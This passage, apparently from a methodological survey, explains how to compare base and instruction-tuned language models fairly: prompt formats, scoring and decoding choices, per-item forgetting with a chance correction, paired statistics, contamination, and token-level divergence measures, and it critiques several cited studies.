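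Maczan also tried to reproduce the template's effect by changing the internal activity of three of the tuned models. The method takes a model's average activity when it is disclaiming and subtracts the average when it is not. The result is a "direction", a list of numbers that can be added back while the model runs. In plain text, without the template, adding the direction raised disclaimer rates from 28% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B. The template alone gave rates of 40%, 52% and 75%. This supports the idea that the template activates something the tuned weights already contain. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where a random direction of the same size also had a large effect, lowering the disclaimer rate by 25 points.

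Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so we can't tell whether the markers would have changed their replies too, and we can't calculate the interaction. Running that condition is useless for base models whose marker embeddings are blank or untrained, but it is well worth doing for some current base models, which have trained markers.

If the base model can't use the chat template, the experimenter can instead give both models the conversation as plain text, using ordinary labels such as "User" and "Assistant" rather than special tokens to mark it as a conversation. The URIAL prompt can also work if both models get it. Lin and colleagues gave it only to base models and used the recommended system prompts for the tuned ones, so their comparison changes both the weights and the prompt.

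Two models and three formats make six conditions, which is few enough for most studies. Each condition should use the same questions so that the researcher can compare answers question by question as well as on average.

### Scoring probabilities or written answers

Researchers can also supply the possible answers and compare the probabilities that each model gives them, as in the false-belief test, instead of having the models write answers. This avoids rambling replies and needs no random sampling, but it measures how probable the supplied answers are rather than what a model would write.

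Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, applied this method to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected reply. The score of a reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is its average log-probability per token:

$$S_M(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log P_M(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. Without this division, longer replies would nearly always score lower, because each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below 1. A model agrees with the benchmark when it gives the preferred reply the higher score. With the same plain prompts for both models, Qwen2.5-7B agreed on 72.6% of 5,120 pairs and its Instruct version on 77.1%. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the tuned models were ahead by at most about a point, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

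A higher probability doesn't mean that the model would choose that reply, or that the reply is better. Li warns that these scores also depend on length, formatting, typical style and how the tokenizer divides the text. This complicates comparisons between a base model and a tuned one, because post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to different styles. Some of the tuned model's extra agreement could come from the preferred replies simply looking more like an assistant's.

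Bondielli and colleagues show how much the scoring method can change the answer. They tested 95 models on 88,910 multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, the model wrote the letter of its choice. For the other, they had a language model turn every option into a complete statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is rain". They gave each statement to the tested model on its own and took the one with the lowest perplexity as its choice. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

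$$\text{perplexity}=P(x_1,\dots,x_N)^{-1/N}$$

where $P(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ is the probability of the whole statement and $N$ is its number of tokens.

Instruction tuning strongly raised accuracy when the models wrote their choice but hardly affected it when they ranked statements. Accuracy at ranking statements also rose only slowly with model size. Bondielli and colleagues infer that tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn its existing preferences into an answer of the requested kind. The results fit that inference, but format may account for some of the tuned models' advantage in written answers, because their questions were worded differently and used a chat template where one was available. The statement scores are also imprecise, because the best and second-best statements usually had almost the same perplexity, and small, incidental differences in wording could decide which ranked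 first.

Not all probability scores are of the second kind. On 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues also tried the standard method, which shows the model the question with all its options and then scores each option as a continuation. Those results rose with model size about as fast as the written answers did. The model still has to read a list of options and select one, even though it writes nothing. A description of a method that scores log-probabilities is therefore incomplete unless it also states what text came before the answer.

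### Stopping, sampling and finding the answer

If the models write answers, the program running them needs a rule for when to stop. A tuned model normally ends its reply with a special token. A base model may answer correctly, then invent another question and answer that too. The usual remedy is a stop sequence, a string that ends the output when it appears. If the prompt contains worked examples, the heading that introduces each question can serve as the stop sequence, as the "Query" heading does for URIAL.

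Limiting the output length is a cruder remedy. Bondielli and colleagues allowed 15 new tokens, which is enough for a one-letter answer but too few for a test that needs written reasoning, while Maczan allowed 500. With a generous limit and no stop sequence, a base model could fill the space with unrelated text, and a judge checking for a particular kind of statement would have more text to find it in.

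Trivial details of the prompt can also affect one model more than the other. Bondielli and colleagues found that a space after the final colon caused problems for several base models, which often ended their output immediately, but not for the tuned models. This is probably because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a space produces a token sequence that was rare in training.

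Sampling settings should normally be the same for both models. Greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used, makes the results easy to reproduce but shows only one answer per prompt. Measuring how often each kind of statement occurs requires repeated sampling, for which Maczan used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen value.

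Finally, a program has to find the answer in the text. Bondielli and colleagues searched for an isolated option letter or the wording of an option, and counted a reply as wrong if it contained more than one. This rule is reasonable, but it marks a base model wrong for repeating the list of options before choosing correctly. Post-training would then appear to improve the model's knowledge when it had only made its replies tidier.

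A study of a different technique shows how large this error can be. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that uses a small network, the router, to select which of a language model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. They traced the whole apparent gain in accuracy to repairs in the format of the answers. With a prompt that already kept the format intact, the router's first choice was always to run the layers normally, so the gain disappeared.

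It is therefore useful to report how many of each model's replies contained no answer that the program could find. If the base model's number is much higher, at least part of the gap in accuracy comes from formatting.

### A case where the settings may decide the result

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the usual view of instruction tuning. It compares eight pairs of base and tuned models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-70B's base model solved 90.8% at least once in 20 tries (pass@20) when given no worked examples, while the tuned model solved 58.2%. With eight examples, the gap narrowed, and the base model solved 95.4% and the tuned model 91.5%.

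But the two models got their 20 tries in different ways. For the base model, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens and continued from each one greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. For the tuned model, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. A temperature $\tau$ changes each token's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 0.05 raises every probability to the 20th power before rescaling. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The second would normally come up two times in five, but at this temperature it comes up about once in 3,300 draws. The tuned model's 20 answers were probably almost all the same, while variety helps on pass@20. Some of the base model's lead must come from this difference in sampling, but the published figures don't show how much. Munjal and colleagues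 leave testing both models with the same sampling method to future work.

The output format differed too. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired any broken JSON. The base models wrote freely. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then picked out the first final answer and ignored any further questions the base model had added.

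One result makes a formatting or extraction problem look likely. With no examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.8% of GSM8K, while the tuned Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, solved 67.6%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than a model less than a thousandth of its size. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 rose to 95.8% and the small model only to 85.8%. Munjal and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that tuned models depend more on examples when they reason. The data fit equally well with another explanation, that the examples helped the models produce an answer the program could read.

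Comparing each model's scores across the two prompts is more informative, because the decoding method stays the same. Adding eight examples to the prompt raised the tuned Llama3-70B's score by 33.4 points and the base model's by 4.6. Whatever the cause, researchers who tried only one of the two prompts would have badly misjudged the gap between the models.

The choice of grading program made a large difference on Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems whose answers often include mathematical notation. With a standard program, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% and its tuned version 78.0%, a gap of 54 problems. With another program, Math-Verify, the scores were 85.2% and 84.4%, a gap of four problems. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's 12.4-point lead under the standard program became an exact tie under Math-Verify.

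Neither program was fully reliable. When Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the typesetting command for the fraction differed from the answer key's. Both programs rejected "C" where the key had the same letter in brackets. If one model more often uses a notation that the grader mishandles, the errors add up over hundreds of problems and look like a difference in ability.

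The results on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, need even more caution. Munjal and colleagues report that the base models of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, had identical scores to two decimal places in six of seven categories. Their overall scores were 61.89% and 62.08%. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example also has the same score in every category as the base version of Qwen3-8B with none. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, and a mix-up of files or table rows is more plausible. The two 3-billion-parameter pairs also show the largest advantages for base models on this benchmark, 22.6 and 33.1 points, so those gaps should not count as evidence until someone has rerun the tests.

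## Scoring the same test items before and after fine-tuning

Suppose a base model answers 70% of a 1,000-question test correctly and its tuned version answers 75%. The tuned model may have kept every right answer and added 50 more, or it may have gained 190 and lost 140. The averages are the same in both cases because they reflect only the net change.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that average scores are especially misleading for knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. So they compare the two models' results question by question.

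### Four outcomes for each item

Each model gets each item right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes per item. The table shows one way accuracy can rise from 70% to 75% on 1,000 items.

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 610 retained | 90 lost |
| **Base model wrong** | 140 gained | 160 still wrong |

Harmon and colleagues call the lost share forgetting, $F$, and the gained share backward transfer, $BT$. With $a_i=1$ for a right answer to item $i$ and $a_i=0$ for a wrong one,

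$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, "pre" means before the training step and "post" means after it. Here $F$ is 9% and $BT$ is 14%. The change in accuracy is $BT-F$, or 5 points, but it gives no hint that 23% of the results changed.

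### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards has forgotten nothing.

To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. With four options, three guesses in four fail. The base model's 300 wrong answers therefore imply 400 guesses, of which 100 were lucky. That leaves 600 answers it knew. In general, if $\bar a$ is accuracy, lucky guesses make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all answers.

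The estimated share of items lost by chance is the share of lucky answers before training times the share of wrong answers after it. For gains, it is the share wrong before times the share lucky after:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})\qquad BT_{\text{chance}}=(1-\bar a^{\text{pre}})\,\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{post}}}{k-1}$$

In the example, the first is $0.10\times0.25$ and the second is $0.30\times0.083$. Both come to 2.5%, and they are always equal because they contain the same factors. The last step subtracts them, with a floor at zero:

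$$F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},0)\qquad BT_{\text{true}}=\max(BT-BT_{\text{chance}},0)$$

That leaves 6.5% of the items lost and 11.5% gained. The base model could really answer 60% of the items, so the model lost about a ninth of those in fine-tuning.

The paper's own example doesn't follow its formulas, so anyone reusing the method should work from the formulas. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, the paper gives a corrected figure of about 6%. The formula gives 8%, because chance accounts for $0.067\times0.30$, or 2%. The conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), still has the error.

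The correction may also be too small. Multiplying the two shares assumes that a question the model guessed at before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards, but hard questions tend to stay hard. In our example, an accuracy of 75% implies that the tuned model didn't know 333 of the answers. Suppose it had forgotten nothing, so that the base model hadn't known those 333 either. The probability of guessing right and then wrong is $\frac14\times\frac34$, so chance could explain about 62 of the 90 losses, rather than 25. But a model that doesn't know an answer may favour the same wrong option every time, which would produce fewer chance losses than guessing evenly among the options.

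### Testing the overall change

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and calculates the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling.

If we treat the two scores as independent, their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1000}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{1000}}\approx0.020$$

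This is 2.0 percentage points. But both models answered the same questions, so we can do better by taking the difference on each one: $+1$ for an item gained, $-1$ for an item lost and 0 for the rest. The average difference is 0.05. The average squared difference is 0.23, the share of items that changed. The variance is the second number minus the square of the first, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.23-0.05^2}{1000}}\approx0.015$$

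or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, narrows from 1.1–8.9 points to 2.0–8.0. Pairing helps because the two models mostly find the same questions easy. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and most of that effect drops out of the difference.

McNemar's test uses only the items that changed. If post-training had no overall effect on accuracy, we would expect the 230 changed items to split about evenly, with 115 lost and 115 gained. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

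$$\chi^2=\frac{(140-90)^2}{140+90}\approx10.9$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 10.9 or more only about once in a thousand tests. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the result here to 10.4. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) makes this correction. When few items have changed, it is safer to calculate the exact probability of the split, treating each changed item as a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact calculation to compare a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B.

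McNemar's test checks whether losses and gains are out of balance, not whether the model has changed. If the model had lost 115 items after post-training and gained 115 others, the statistic would be zero.

Some tests give scores on a scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well their probabilities match US population statistics. It found that instruction tuning raised some models' scores and lowered others', with no substantial change overall. McNemar's test doesn't apply to such scores, but the paired standard error does.

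Both calculations treat the questions as independent. If several questions concern the same passage, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for a model's tendency to do well or badly on all the questions about a passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for a single model's score was about three times the ordinary standard error.

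If you test 100 subjects separately at a 5% threshold, about five will look significant even if nothing has changed. The same problem arises when you compare a base model with checkpoints from several training stages. For comparisons of more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends both pairing by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

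### Running the same model twice

A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

Prediction noise can look like forgetting. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is $p(1-p)$. Miller gives an example in which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is one sixth. Between two runs of the same model, about 17% of items would then change from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right, with no training in between. Most real tests have more questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the figure should usually be lower.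 Running the base model twice and counting the changes is an easy way to measure it.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness but can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right answer to a true-or-false question falls from 51% to 49%, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and suggests using the answer probabilities or averaging several sampled answers to each question.

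Averaging can greatly reduce the difference needed for significance. Wang gives the example of two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between them has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times. To check their chance correction, they also used a stricter measure in the conference version, counting an item as lost only if the base model was right in two runs and the tuned model was wrong in both. The two measures were highly correlated across the sub-benchmarks. This is good evidence that the corrected figures show where the losses are concentrated, but weaker evidence that they show how large the losses are.

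### What instruction tuning changed

The full study covers nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, with 12 benchmarks divided into almost 100 subdomains. Nine of these combinations are ordinary instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Prompts for the base models included worked examples so that the answers would be in the right format, while prompts for the tuned models used instructions and, where available, a chat template.

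Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting from instruction tuning as low to moderate, where moderate means 10% to 20%. After the chance correction, the nine models lost 6.7% to 13.0% of items across all subjects and gained 7.4% to 11.4%. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Subject group | Qwen2.5 7B: lost | Qwen2.5 7B: gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
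| Culture | 16.5% | 5.2% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 15.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Language | 9.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Liberal arts | 6.6% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 5.4% | 11.9% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Common sense | 5.4% | 17.5% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Logic | 8.4% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 19.0% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All | 8.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

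Even after the correction, more than a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's results changed with instruction tuning. Its overall losses and gains differed by only 0.6 points, so comparing average scores would miss most of this change. Gains in mathematics, logic and science offset most of the losses in culture and knowledge.

The group names are misleading. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sports and the other about film recommendations. "Knowledge" combines two sets of general-knowledge questions with object counting and questions about short stories. Most of the academic subjects, such as history, law and medicine, are in the liberal arts and science groups, where these two models lost only 5% to 8%. The results are therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning erases facts in general.

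Part of the 19-point gains in mathematics may come from the prompts. Seven of the nine mathematics tasks come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. In the 2025 version of the paper, the base models answered MMLU questions without writing out their reasoning, while the tuned models were told to think step by step.

Losses generally fell as models got larger. For Qwen2.5, they went from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, and for Qwen2.5-Coder from 13.0% to 8.4%. The paper's main text on instruction tuning says that larger models gain more, but the summary just below it says that they tend to gain less. The paper's tables fit the summary better, though they show no clear trend. From the smallest model to the largest, Qwen2.5 gained 10.5%, 11.0%, 8.9% and 8.2%, and Qwen2.5-Coder gained 7.4%, 9.3%, 8.6% and 7.6%.

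Training base models to reason at length produced similar losses and larger gains. Overall, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.3% of items and gained 15.4%. In mathematics, it gained 35.0%.

### Lost or harder to elicit

If the tuned model misses an item that the base model answered correctly, it may still have the knowledge but fail to give the right answer under the test conditions. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many gains probably reflect better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

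Prompting and grading can make a model seem to have forgotten much more than it has. Qwen2.5-Coder, when tested with a chat template and no worked examples, seemed to have forgotten a lot during further pretraining on code. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included examples. The model had often put its answers inside code, where the grading program couldn't find them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had apparently lost 21.4% of items compared with its base model, but mainly because it ignored the answer format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Its results were less extreme when another language model extracted the answers.

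A sample of the lost items is therefore worth reading and retesting, either with another prompt or several times. If the tuned model then answers a question reliably, fine-tuning did not erase the knowledge needed to answer it. Continued failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different prompt might have worked.

Later training can also bring back abilities that seemed lost. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning caused the largest relative changes, while preference tuning caused smaller ones and could partly recover lost abilities. This is consistent with some of the abilities having only been suppressed, though preference tuning might also have taught them again. The paper also found marked changes in robustness and default behaviour, which a count of right and wrong answers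 can miss.

### When the test has leaked into the training data

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score too high. It is tempting to think that this doesn't matter when comparing a base model with its tuned version, since both have seen the same leaked questions. But if $L_B$ and $L_T$ are the amounts by which the leak raises the base and tuned scores,

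$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=\Delta_{\text{without leak}}+(L_T-L_B)$$

The leak cancels only if it helps both models equally.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model on 25 billion more tokens. For one version, they inserted five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. They then gave both versions the same clean post-training, using either SFT or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

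Just after training on the test questions, the contaminated models scored much higher than the clean ones, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the advantage had almost vanished. Post-training brought the advantage back, to more than two points in every case but one and as much as four points for the smallest model. In a before-and-after comparison, this lead would look like extra improvement from post-training, and some of the leaked questions would count as items gained.

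To check whether the contaminated models had improved at mathematics and programming, Kocyigit and Yildirim also used tests that hadn't leaked, such as GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After SFT, the extra advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, so it was probably memorisation. After GRPO, a smaller advantage also appeared on the tests that hadn't leaked, which suggests that the models had learned something more general from the leaked questions.

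The post-training used the training questions from the same benchmarks, so it may have strengthened recall of the leaked answers more than general instruction tuning would. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The size of the effect in a commercial model is therefore uncertain, and its direction depends on when the leak happened. If the test questions appeared near the end of base training, the base model's score might still be inflated, and the comparison could understate the gain from post-training.

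Evaluators can check whether test questions leaked into the training data by repeating the comparison on new or altered questions of similar difficulty. A much larger gain on the public test than on the new one suggests a leak, although post-training aimed at the public test's format could produce the same pattern.

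## Comparing next-token predictions

Accuracy tests score each answer as right or wrong. Next-token probabilities give much more detail, because a 300-token reply has 300 places to compare the models. If both models have public weights and share a tokenizer, a researcher can give them the same text and read both probability distributions at every position. The difference between the two distributions is called the token distribution shift.

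The text to score can come from the tuned model, the base model or another source, and this choice affects which differences the comparison can detect.

### Ranking the tuned model's words

Lin and colleagues scored the tuned model's text, using Llama-2-7B and its Chat version. Let $q$ be a request and $o_1, o_2, \dots$ the tokens of the chat model's answer. The base rank $\eta_t$ is the place of the token $o_t$ in the base model's list of likely next tokens, after the base model has read the request and the answer so far:

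$$\eta_t = 1+\#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v\mid q,o_{<t})>P_{\text{base}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\}$$

Here $o_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\#$ counts the tokens $v$ to which the base model assigns a higher probability than $o_t$. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

One example is the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" The key word in the chat model's answer, "Chihuahua", and most of the details about the dog's weight and length are at unshifted positions, where the base model would have chosen the same words given the preceding text. The chat model mostly changes how the answer starts. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can complete a fluent answer by itself.

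Across all the requests, 77.7% of tokens were at unshifted positions and 14.5% at marginal ones, so 92.2% were among the base model's top three predictions. The remaining 7.8% were mostly words of style and caution. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open a reply politely, "However", "cannot" and the first part of "apologize" introduce a warning or refusal, and the first part of "Remember" begins a closing reminder. The shifted share was even smaller for two other pairs, at 4.8% for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot trained from Llama-2-7B using SFT alone, and 5.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

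Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the idea that tuning mainly teaches a style. The percentages accurately describe these models, but it is easy to infer too much from them, because much of any text is predictable. For example, the tokenizer splits "Siegel", the surname of one of Superman's creators, into "Sie" and "gel". After "Jerry Sie", almost any competent model will predict "gel", and that counts as agreement. The small share of tokens that shift can also include the ones that determine the answer. In a 300-token reply, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and changing just one from "can" to "cannot" can reverse the answer.

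The two models also had different prompts. According to the appendix by Lin and colleagues, the chat model had its official template, while the base model had the request under a "Query" heading. In the appendix's example, the chat model's prompt also includes a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe, which the base model's prompt lacks. Some of the shift towards polite and cautious words may therefore come from that instruction rather than from the weights. The marker that ends a reply tops the list of shifted tokens for all three pairs, probably partly because of format too, since the base model's prompt sets off the answer with a row of punctuation marks that the base model would be likely to close. Running the chat model with the base model's prompt as well would separate these effects.

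### Measuring the size of a shift

Rank depends on the order of the tokens and ignores how much their probabilities changed. Divergences use the whole distribution. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a tuned distribution $T$ and a base distribution $B$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(T\parallel B)=\sum_{v}T(v)\ln\frac{T(v)}{B(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The logarithm compares the two models' probabilities for a token, and the factor $T(v)$ weights that comparison by how often the tuned model would choose the token. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

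Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(T\parallel B)=0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx-0.179+0.785+0\approx0.61$$

Since $e^{0.61}$ is about 1.8, the tuned model typically gives the tokens it produces about 1.8 times the probability that the base model gives them. KL divergence depends on the order of the models, and weighting by the base model's probabilities instead gives a $D_{\text{KL}}(B\parallel T)$ of 0.78. The divergence becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first model might produce, which can easily happen when a program keeps only the most likely tokens to save memory.

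The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems. It compares each distribution with their average, $M=\frac12(B+T)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(B,T)=\tfrac12D_{\text{KL}}(B\parallel M)+\tfrac12D_{\text{KL}}(T\parallel M)$$

In the example, $M$ has probabilities 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The two KL terms are 0.142 and 0.174, and their average, the JS divergence, is about 0.16 nats. The JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

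By rank, the shift in this example is marginal, because the tuned model's most likely token already ranked second in the base model. But the divergence is large, because the probability of the base model's top token fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, counts any JS divergence above 0.1 as high. At the high-divergence positions in its two main models, over 80% and over 90% of the tuned model's top tokens were already in the base model's top three. Most of those positions would therefore count as unshifted or marginal under Lin and colleagues' categories.

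Rank can also exaggerate how much tuning changed a prediction. Suppose a base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and tuning swaps the first and last probabilities. The tuned model's most likely token then has a base rank of 4, so the position counts as shifted. But the KL divergence is less than 0.002 nats, and nobody reading samples from the two models would notice the difference.

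Real cases can be nearly as close. Lin and colleagues show that when Llama-2-7B-Chat described the creators of Superman as "two American comic book artists and writers", it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. The position is marginal because of the chat model's three-point lead, and the base model's choice might only have reversed the two nouns.

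A token can also keep its rank while its probability rises steeply. Tuned models often assign very high probability to particular ways of beginning a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B assigns a probability of 0.995 to its most likely opening token on GSM8K, while the base model's first-token distribution is much more spread out. If the same token ranked first in both models, comparing ranks would miss this change.

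The shift is usually largest at the start of a reply. In Lin and colleagues' data, KL divergence falls as the answer goes on, and the average base rank is below 5 soon after the fifth token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They scored harmful answers that neither Llama-2-7B nor its Chat version had written, and the divergence between the two models was far higher over the first few answer tokens than over later ones.

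### The base model follows the tuned model's lead

The main weakness of scoring the tuned model's text is that the base model never generates its own reply. At every position, it is given the tuned model's reply so far, which already leads toward an answer. For example, a base model whose training data covered dog breeds will predict "Chihuahua" after "Thank you for asking! The smallest dog breed is the". Given only the question, it might have produced more questions about dogs instead of an answer.

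Two models can therefore agree at most positions and still write very different replies. The base model disagreed with Llama-2-7B-Chat's choice at 22.3% of positions. If those disagreements were spread at random, the first would come on average at the fourth or fifth token ($1/0.223\approx4.5$). A base model decoding greedily by itself would diverge from the chat model's reply at that point, and its later predictions would be conditioned on its own text. Disagreements cluster near the start, so the first one probably comes even sooner.

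This also affects the finding that shifts shrink over the course of a reply. Tuning may mainly change how replies begin. Alternatively, the base model's predictions may move closer to the tuned model's as the reply gets longer, because there is more assistant-style text to condition on. In that case, the comparison doesn't show how much tuning changed the later tokens' probabilities in other contexts.

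### Scoring the base model's own text

When the base model writes the text and the tuned model scores it, the comparison reveals a different set of changes. Behaviors that tuning removed, such as wandering off topic or inventing a second question, rarely appear in the tuned model's replies. They are common in the base model's text, and the tuned model's probabilities show which ones have become unlikely.

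*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores text from both models. It compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same model after on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from another model's probabilities for each token. Both versions answered the same hard mathematics problems, and then each version scored all 1.84 million tokens of the answers. The measure for a token $y_t$ after the text $c_t$ is

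$$\Delta_t=\ln P_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid c_t)-\ln P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid c_t)$$

A value above 1 or below −1 means the token's probability changed by a factor of more than 2.7. This was true of 8.5% of tokens in the tuned model's answers and 7.1% in the base model's. The changes were mostly increases in the tuned model's answers and mostly decreases in the base model's.

The opposite signs are expected whatever changes the training made, because both models sampled from their full distributions. At any position in the tuned model's text, the expected value of $\Delta_t$ is exactly $D_{\text{KL}}(T\parallel B)$, which can't be negative. In the base model's text it is $-D_{\text{KL}}(B\parallel T)$, which can't be positive. Each model therefore gives its own text, on average, a log-probability at least as high as the other model does. The useful results are the size of the changes and the particular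 words affected.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a similar design to study factual claims. It measures $D_{\text{KL}}(B\parallel T)$ on the base model's answers and $D_{\text{KL}}(T\parallel B)$ on the trained model's, so the weights always come from the model that wrote the text. It then averages the divergence separately over supported and unsupported names and facts. Comparing the two averages shows whether training changed predictions more on unsupported claims. A single average over all tokens would obscure this difference, since most tokens in a reply aren't part of a factual claim.

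### Scoring text that neither model wrote

Text that neither model wrote doesn't favour either model's style, and the same documents can be used to compare many pairs of models. Perplexity is the usual summary measure, and it is lower when a model predicts the text better.

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. They calculated perplexity per word, so they multiplied the probabilities of each word's tokens.

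| Model | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.86 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.77 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B after DPO | 12.76 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.76 |

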